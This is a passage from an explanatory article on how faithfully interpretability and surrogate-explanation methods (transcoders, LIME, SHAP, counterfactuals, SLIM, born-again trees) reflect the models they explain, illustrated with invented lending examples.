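The error terms are residuals, and the lender could record one for Ana in the same way. The surrogate gives her 698 points and the lender's formula gives her 500, so her residual is −198. Adding it to the surrogate's score restores the exact result. A reader could tell from the residual that the surrogate is missing something that lowered her score a great deal, but not that the cause was a fraud flag. The residual would also be wrong if her application changed. If the lender removed the flag, the formula would give Ana 700 points, but the surrogate plus her old residual would still give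 500.

For each prompt, a language model has one residual for every layer and token, and each residual is a long list of numbers. The residuals show where the readable account is incomplete and by how much, which is more information than an average fidelity score gives. But researchers still have to find out what the missing part of the computation does.

On unusual prompts, the simplification can miss nearly all of the model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling and irregular capital letters, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. They note that this is unsurprising, because the prompt was unlike the text used to train the transcoder. Claude 3.5 Haiku is much larger than the models in the bracket experiments,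 but the simplification again failed on an unfamiliar kind of input, though this time the error nodes made the failure visible.

The error terms do not record every gap, however. The local version takes its attention weights from the original, so the graph doesn't explain why the model moved information from one place to another. When asked what year the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly chose answer B, 1945. The graph showed that it answered "B" because of a unit that responds to text after "(B)", but didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. Since no error term marks this omission, a graph can have a high completeness score and still leave out the main reason for an answer.

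Some researchers are now trying to make attention readable too. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, OpenMOSS has added sparse attention components to the transcoders. The group calls the result a "Complete Replacement Model", and the site can generate its graphs for a model with 1.7 billion weights. "Complete" refers to the parts that the method replaces, not to the explanation.

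### The same output by a different route

Even the readable units may work differently from the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same change in the local version and in the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means exactly the same direction. The differences grew considerably over further layers. In another test, the influence of one unit on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first unit off in the original. The graphs are therefore a good source of hypotheses, but they do not replace experiments on the original model.

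Cross-layer transcoders can also make a computation look shorter than it is. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer showed a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen units, which the cross-layer version collapsed into units at the first layer. The separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark units reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph left out. If the original model works that way, the cross-layer graph misrepresents how it reaches the answer.

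Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a case in which the correct mechanism is known. The original network computes the absolute value of each number in a list, using two simple operations per number:

$$|x_i|=\text{ReLU}(x_i)+\text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A transcoder trained on varied lists learned this method. Olah then made one particular list, which starts with three ones and is otherwise zero, account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder now added a unit that recognised that list and produced the whole answer at once, although the original treats the list like any other. Memorising it let the transcoder use fewer active units, which the sparsity penalty rewards.

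To see what can go wrong, suppose that a simplified version of such a unit adds $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$ to each of the first three outputs and that no other unit is active nearby. For the repeated list, it correctly gives 1, 1, 1. If the first number falls to 0.9, the original gives 0.9, 1, 1, but this unit gives 0.9 for all three. The error term for the repeated list is zero, so it doesn't reveal this problem. Like the surrogate's advice to Ben about his debt, the transcoder's prediction of what a change would do is wrong, even though its output for the actual case is right.

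Olah found that the memorising unit disappeared when the transcoder was also trained to respond to small changes in the input as the original does. He calls the work very preliminary and notes that a perfect match may not be desirable in a real language model, where overlapping concepts blur these responses.

### Testing an interpretation on new kinds of data

*Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should treat an interpretation as a scientific hypothesis and test it outside the data that produced it. If they check it only on similar data, they may get an illusion of understanding. The paper cites earlier work on the language model BERT, in which single neurons seemed to represent simple concepts partly because the data sets covered a narrow range of text.

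Biderman and colleagues propose that researchers change the data so that the supposed mechanism still applies but competing shortcuts no longer work, which is a more specific test than trying unusual inputs at random. The interpretation should then predict when the model will succeed, when it will fail and which interventions would change the result. The invented records used to expose the overdraft surrogate were a simple test of this kind.

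*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives a similar example from machine translation. A component that affects the gender of translated words might represent gender directly, or it might represent a person's profession, which is correlated with gender. Both interpretations hold up when researchers repeat the analysis, but they lead to different predictions for new kinds of data. Sentences about male nurses and female engineers could help show which is right. This matters to a developer who wants to correct the translations, because each interpretation calls for changing something different.

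A high score on a standard evaluation isn't enough to answer such questions. Sparse autoencoders are related to transcoders but reconstruct a network's states instead of its computations. Shi and colleagues describe how versions whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Comparing an interpretation with a random baseline is therefore a useful check before testing it on new data.

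A simplified model can pass one test on new data and fail another. In the bracket experiment, one-hot attention matched the original on new patterns and failed only when the nesting became deeper. Researchers therefore have to choose tests that suit the intended use of the interpretation. If the goal is to learn what would have changed a particular answer, the test has to use altered versions of that prompt and run the original model on them without the saved error terms.

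## Methods that keep the single case in view

### Checking the residual first

A lender that withholds the surrogate's reason whenever the surrogate and the original model differ must choose whether to compare their decisions or their scores. Comparing decisions finds only 75 of the invented lender's 100 flagged applicants and misses Ben. Comparing scores finds all 100, because their residuals are −198 and everyone else's are +2, so any limit between 2 and 198 points on the size of the residual separates the two groups.

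Checking the residual for each applicant adds little computation, since the lender has to run the original model anyway. But a large residual, like a transcoder's error term, doesn't explain the decision, so someone then has to examine the application with the original model. Residuals also rarely divide neatly into small and large. If a surrogate missed every applicant's score by about 20 points, no cutoff would identify the people with the worst explanations.

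A small residual can mislead too. The overdraft surrogate has a residual of zero for every refusal it matches for the wrong reason. Omitted factors can also cancel out. Suppose the lender's formula added 200 points for a guarantor, guarantors were as rare as fraud flags, and the surrogate left out both. An applicant with a flag and a guarantor would have a residual of zero, although the surrogate omitted the two largest influences on her score.

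### Separate formulas for separate regions

A regional surrogate divides the cases into groups and fits a simple formula in each. *Surrogate Locally-Interpretable Models with Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced SLIM, which came closest to the forests' predictions on most of the numerical data sets in the 2026 comparison. SLIM first fits one additive formula, with a curve for each factor, to the original model's outputs. If the curves are flexible enough, any remaining error must come from interactions between factors. SLIM then tests splits at many cut-offs of every factor, fits a new additive formula on each side, and keeps the split that reduces the squared error most. It repeats this within each group, then removes splits that help little.

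SLIM's search can find interactions that CART misses. The online shop's fraud model sends an order for checking when either the card or the address is foreign, but not both. Splitting on the card doesn't help CART, because half of the orders on each side still need checking. SLIM fits a formula on each side before it evaluates the split. Both formulas are exact, because a foreign address always leads to a check when the card is domestic and never does when the card is foreign. But if the rule depends on the parity of three factors, one split leaves a two-factor parity rule on each side. No additive formula can fit that rule, so the split brings no improvement and SLIM stops.

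Hu and colleagues tested SLIM as a surrogate for an XGBoost model, using 100,000 simulated records with several interactions. Some interactions applied only when one factor was above zero, and SLIM first split on that factor at about zero. SLIM also measured how much the other factors' curves changed after the split. Two factors accounted for 99% of the change, and both did interact with the splitting factor. A tree with 32 regions had an R-squared of 0.992 on test data. Hu and colleagues found 32 formulas hard to interpret, so they pruned the tree to 12 nodes, which lowered the R-squared to 0.985 and raised the mean squared residual from 0.071 to 0.123.

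The choice of regions matters as well as their number. *KLIME*, an older method, groups similar records without considering the original model's outputs. *Locally Interpretable Models and Effects based on Supervised Partitioning (LIME-SUP)* (2018), which describes a forerunner of SLIM, reports a closer match to the model when regions are chosen using those outputs. To find such regions with 100 factors and 50 cut-offs each, SLIM has to compare 5,000 splits and fit 10,000 formulas, although Hu and colleagues save time by reusing sums from one fit to the next. Mairhöfer and colleagues warn that strong local interactions may still require a large tree.

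For someone like Ben, a regional surrogate is an improvement only if analysts don't drop the factor that decided his case while building it. Hu and colleagues suggest that analysts may give SLIM only the most important factors, and the fraud flag ranks last by average importance. In one simulation, they also removed splits that brought less than 2% of the improvement from the tree's first split. A split that matters only to a small group can easily fall below that threshold.

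### LIME and the size of the neighbourhood

Local methods drop the requirement to describe everyone. To explain the output for case $x$, LIME generates $N$ artificial cases $z_k$, runs the original model $f$ on them, and fits a short linear formula $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}\pi_x(z_k)\big(f(z_k)-g(z_k)\big)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-d(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the case and $\Omega$ penalises long formulas. The width $\sigma$ sets how quickly other cases lose influence with distance. The weight is 0.37 at a distance of one width and 0.02 at two. If the original model is linear, as the lender's is, and the formula may use every factor, LIME recovers the true coefficients. Otherwise the coefficients describe an average slope over the neighbourhood.

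That neighbourhood is often large. LIME's default width is $\tfrac34\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ factors, or about 3.4 for a credit model with 20 factors. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, argue that such a width is not truly local. They compared LIME with LEMON and their own method, HF-LIME. LIME draws artificial cases widely and reweights them, while LEMON draws them from inside the neighbourhood. HF-LIME also draws from inside the neighbourhood, but fits connected line segments instead of a straight line. The table gives the typical error, in units of probability, for a forest of 200 trees trained on diabetes data.

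| Width | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.072 | 0.036 | 0.009 |
| 1.0 | 0.105 | 0.088 | 0.054 |
| 2.25 (the default for nine factors) | 0.247 | 0.100 | 0.062 |
| 4.0 | 0.419 | 0.096 | 0.060 |

At the default width, LIME's formula is typically off by 25 percentage points, which makes it too inaccurate to supply the reason in a refusal letter. The two alternatives are much more accurate, but they draw cases in every direction with equal probability, so they ignore the links between factors and can generate descriptions of people who could not exist.

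Narrowing the neighbourhood reduces the errors but can make the explanation useless. A forest's output changes in steps, so a small enough neighbourhood contains only one output value, and a formula with all its coefficients at zero fits it perfectly without explaining the decision.

Because LIME's cases are random, two runs can also give the same person different explanations. *BELLA* (Radulovic, Bifet and Suchanek, 2023) avoids this by using only real records. The method sorts the records by distance from the case and fits a linear formula to ever larger groups. It keeps the group with the best guaranteed agreement, a measure that rewards both a close fit and a large group. In one example, the model's output was 551, the formula gave 557, and the same formula applied to 476 other cases. The method makes explanations repeatable and easier to check. But it first discards factors that the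 others nearly duplicate, and the original model might have used one of the discarded factors. It also doesn't run the original model on new cases, so it can't test whether a factor is only a stand-in for another.

### Shapley contributions

The contributions in the lender's formula were easy to calculate because each factor has its own points. When factors interact, the contribution of one depends on which others are already known. The Shapley value, which SHAP uses, averages over every order in which the factors could become known:

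$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\not\ni j}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\big(v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big)$$

There are $d$ factors, $S$ is a group of them that excludes factor $j$, and $v(S)$ is the model's average output when the factors in $S$ have this case's values. The contributions add up to the difference between the case's output and the average output.

Contributions can add up exactly and still not show how the model works. If 10% of cards and 10% of addresses are foreign, the shop's fraud model sends 18% of orders for checking. For an order with both foreign, knowing only one of the two raises the chance of a check to 90%, and knowing both lowers it to zero. Each factor's contribution is $\tfrac12(0.9-0.18)+\tfrac12(0-0.9)=-0.09$. The contributions are also −0.09 each when both are domestic, so the two kinds of order get the same explanation, which doesn't show that the model compares the card with the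 address.

The result also depends on how an analyst fills in the unknown factors. For example, the lender that refuses everyone with a missed payment may assess an applicant who missed one and is overdrawn. If the analyst averages over real applicants who share the known facts, overdrawn applicants have a 95% chance of refusal, compared with 20% for all applicants. The missed payment then contributes 0.425 and the overdraft 0.375, although the model never uses overdrafts. If the analyst draws the unknown factors independently of the known ones, the contributions are 0.8 and zero, which is correct. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, note that the most widely used software takes the second approach. This approach makes the contributions depend partly on the model's outputs for combinations that never occur, so an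 organisation could change those outputs to alter its explanations without altering any real decision.

Calculating exact Shapley values takes a lot of computation, because 20 factors form over a million groups. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) proposes calculating them from a SLIM tree, a surrogate for the original model, so the tree's errors carry over to the values.

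### Counterfactuals and what they guarantee

One run of the original model is enough to verify a counterfactual, but a case may have several equally short ones. Ben has two, and a tool that reports only one hides the other.

Günther and colleagues distinguish "weak" from "strong" counterfactuals. A weak counterfactual is any case with the opposite decision, and a strong one is the closest such case, so any smaller change would leave the decision the same. Practical tools search from the person's case until they find a nearby approval, so they give only the weak kind. If an applicant learns from such a tool that an income of £45,000 would be enough, she cannot conclude that £44,000 would be too little, or even that £46,000 would also be enough.

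### When an explanation is informative

Günther and colleagues test whether a reader can learn more about a model from an explanation than from the output alone. For example, the explanation "You scored 320 because your score was 320" is faithful but useless because it only repeats the output. The test starts with the set of models the reader considers possible, such as all decision trees. The output for one person, $f(x_0)$, narrows this set to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$, the models that give her the same output. The explanation narrows it further to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$, the models for which the same explanation also holds.

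Ruling out a few odd models isn't enough. The explanation has to reduce the variety of behaviour that remains possible, which they measure by Rademacher complexity:

$$R_n(\mathcal{F})=\mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{g\in\mathcal{F}}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i\,g(x_i)\right]$$

This takes $n$ random cases, gives each a label $\sigma_i$ of +1 or −1 by the toss of a coin, and asks how well the best-fitting model in the set can match the labels. An explanation is **informative** if

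$$R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}})<R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}})$$

According to one theorem about SHAP, a person's Shapley contributions are never informative if the reader knows only that the model is a decision tree of unlimited depth. The contributions depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for cases that exactly match the person on at least one factor. When factors such as income vary continuously, a random sample almost surely contains no such match. A deep enough tree can isolate each sampled person in a tiny leaf, assign any output there, and still produce the reported contributions, so the reader learns nothing from them about how the model treats those people.

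The other theorems follow the same pattern. Slopes, which LIME approximates, are uninformative if the model can be any differentiable function. Weak counterfactuals and rules that hold for most but not all of the cases they cover are uninformative if the model can be a decision tree of any depth.

Several conditions make explanations informative again:

- The organisation can establish that the model is simple. Contributions and weak counterfactuals become informative for trees of limited depth, and slopes for functions whose slopes are limited and change gradually.
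- It can guarantee that the explanation changes only gradually within a stated distance of the case. This makes slopes informative if the model's slopes are also limited.
- It can make a statement that holds throughout a region. A rule without exceptions is informative however complex the model is, and so is a strong counterfactual.

Telling Ben that the lender refuses everyone with a fraud flag meets the last condition. His list of contributions might not meet it, although the theorem about SHAP doesn't cover the lender's model, which has three yes-or-no factors and so only eight kinds of applicant.

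The results have less bearing on a single refusal than the word "uninformative" suggests. A weak counterfactual may reveal almost nothing about how the model treats other people, yet an applicant who can make exactly the suggested change has what she needs. Günther and colleagues consider the objection that an explanation need only concern one decision. They reply that the methods themselves examine other cases, so the explanation should narrow down what the model could do in those cases. That standard is reasonable for an auditor but demanding for an applicant. Their definition also doesn't measure how much an explanation reveals. Their view that current local methods are hard to reconcile with the AI Act therefore goes beyond what they prove.

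### Disagreement between local methods

Analysts who apply two local methods to the same output often get different explanations. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often encountered such disagreements. They then compared six methods on tables, text and images. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with seven factors, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the factors in partly opposite orders for several defendants. For a network that classified news articles, most pairs agreed on the position of fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On images, however, LIME and SHAP agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over large patches.

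Some of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. A higher income would add 100 points to Ben's score, so a method that reports slopes gives income a positive sign. A method that reports contributions gives it a negative sign, because his low income puts him 50 points below average. Both signs are correct. The experiments fit this explanation, since two methods based on plain slopes agreed strongly with each other, as did two that combine slopes with the factors' values, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly.

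The different questions that explanation methods answer can't account for all of their disagreement. Disagreement was similar or stronger for neural networks compared with logistic regressions, which suggests that complex models are also harder to approximate. Settings matter too. In later experiments by Shrestha and colleagues, LIME's error for the diabetes forest rose almost sixfold between the narrowest and widest neighbourhoods.

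Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of the responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. A better approach is to decide first whether the person needs to know how much each feature contributed to the decision, what changes would alter it, or which facts were enough to produce it, and then to test the answer on the original model.

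### Building a global account from local ones

Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2018), in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, proposed reversing the usual order by starting from single cases. Their approach derives a rule for every training case by running the original model on nearby cases, then merges similar rules step by step into a smaller set that describes the whole model. For instance, two rules for refusing credit, each with different limits on the same two account balances, might become one rule about the sum of the balances, which could reveal a quantity that the model computes internally.

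The proposal assumes that the model behaves simply around most cases and that similar cases have similar explanations. Pedreschi and colleagues argue that a model that violated these assumptions everywhere would probably be overfitted. That is plausible, but a good model can still behave in a complicated way around a few people's cases.

For the lender, the first step would produce the rule "refuse anyone with a fraud flag" for applicants like Ana. Fitting a global surrogate to average agreement never involves evaluating this rule separately. The merging step could still remove it, because merging is designed for simplicity as well as fidelity and the rule covers only 1% of applicants. An organisation can avoid the loss by keeping each person's local rule on file and using the merged set only as an overview. Ben has two separate grounds for refusal, so he needs two rules. If the first step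 stops after finding one sufficient rule, his explanation may omit the flag.

### Letting a readable model decide some of the cases

A hybrid model uses a readable model to decide some cases and sends the rest to a black box. Its **coverage** is the share of cases that the readable model decides. For those cases, the stated reason is the real one because the black box was not used.

The bank's small tree could become part of a hybrid. The tree agrees with the forest best for the 810 borrowers with no missed payment and with debts of at most 40% of income. If the tree accepts all of them and the forest decides the other 190, coverage is 81%. The forest would then make every refusal, so the tree would give no reasons to the refused borrowers, who need them most. If the tree also refuses the 150 borrowers with missed payments, coverage rises to 96%. The forest refuses 30 of the remaining 40,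 so 150 of the 180 refusals have a readable reason. With both rules, the bank accepts 35 people the forest would have refused and refuses 15 it would have accepted.

Overall coverage can therefore be misleading, so an organisation should report coverage separately for refusals. The rule that divides cases between the tree and the forest must also be readable. If the bank let the tree decide only where the forest was confident, the forest would influence every result, and the tree's reason would again be incomplete.

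### One tree that reproduces the whole forest

A surrogate for a forest or other tree ensemble can match the model exactly. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) describes how to find the smallest single tree that gives the same class as the forest for every possible input. The original "born-again" trees were only approximations.

The method relies on the fact that a forest's output can change only at a cut-off that one of its trees uses. These cut-offs divide all possible inputs into cells, and the forest gives one class throughout each cell. For a region $R$ made of such cells, the depth of the shallowest exact tree is

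$$\Phi(R)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } R \text{ has only one class}\\[2pt] \min\limits_{\text{cuts}}\big\{1+\max\big(\Phi(R_{\text{left}}),\Phi(R_{\text{right}})\big)\big\} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The algorithm solves small regions, stores the answers and uses them for larger ones, skipping cuts that cannot improve the result. The work grows quickly, since ten factors with nine cut-offs each give 10 billion cells and about $2.5\times10^{17}$ regions. Vidal and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance quickly, and that even checking whether a given tree matches a forest is NP-hard. They still found optimal trees for many data sets of practical interest. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) notes that computing time will eventually grow exponentially with the number of factors, and mentions a faster version that guarantees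 an exact match but not the smallest tree.

The exact tree may be too large to read. Its depth can equal the combined depth of all the forest's trees, or 5,000 questions for 500 trees that are each ten questions deep. Vidal and colleagues report that real trees usually stay well below this limit, which only specially constructed forests tend to reach. A forest counts as a tree of limited depth under one of Günther and colleagues' conditions, but their proof for SHAP uses samples of at least $2^K$ cases for depth $K$. At a depth of 5,000, that is about $10^{1505}$ cases, so the condition is useful only for shallow trees.

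An exact tree gives the same class as the forest for every possible application, so it correctly shows how changes to an application would affect the decision and which facts are sufficient for it. It doesn't necessarily reproduce the forest's probabilities. A single route through the tree may also be an incomplete explanation. An exact tree for the lender's decisions could test income first and then, for low incomes, debt. Ben would reach "refuse" after two tests, neither of which concerns his flag. He would have to follow the branches for low debt to learn that the flag would still lead to a refusal. An exact tree that tests the flag first has the same maximum depth and one leaf fewer, but Ben's route through it would show only the flag.

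### Using a readable model from the start

The main objection to Rudin's recommendation of readable models is that they may be less accurate. Vidal and Ferry's survey contains support for both sides. Where many models predict almost equally well, an organisation may be able to choose a simple one without losing accuracy. In several studies they cite, searching for the best small tree as a whole, instead of choosing one question at a time, improved accuracy on new cases by a few percentage points. Some of the apparent loss of accuracy from using readable trees therefore came from the way analysts built them.

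Vidal and Ferry also write that single trees are rarely competitive on complex prediction tasks, where forests and boosted trees still dominate. Additive formulas and scoring systems, which add up a few whole-number points, are also readable and are common in credit and intensive care. One method for fitting scoring systems, Supersparse Linear Integer Models, is also called SLIM but is unrelated to the regional surrogate. Exact fitting has limits too. For example, CORELS, which finds the best ordered list of rules, can handle hundreds of thousands of records but only a small number of factors.

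The simulation by Hu and colleagues shows that the accuracy lost by replacing a black box with a surrogate can depend on the surrogate's size. Random noise that no model could predict contributed about 0.25 to each model's mean squared error. Beyond that, the XGBoost model had an error of 0.044 on test data, the regional surrogate with 32 regions 0.039, and the pruned version 0.105. The larger surrogate could therefore have replaced the black box without any loss of accuracy, but the more readable pruned version had more than twice the avoidable error. Hu and colleagues add that a single tree of this kind doesn't predict as well when they fit it directly to the outcomes, so the black box was still useful for training.

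None of this settles the question for a particular task, but an organisation can train both kinds of model on its own records and compare them on new cases. If accuracy fell by half a percentage point, an organisation making 200,000 decisions a year would make 1,000 more errors, which it can weigh against the value of giving everyone a true reason.

A readable model can leave out a rare factor just as a surrogate can, but with different consequences. If the invented lender made its decisions with the three-leaf tree that ignores fraud flags, it would approve 75 flagged applicants whom its present formula refuses, which might cost it money. But Ben's refusal would depend only on his income and debt, so he would get the loan if he paid off enough of the debt.
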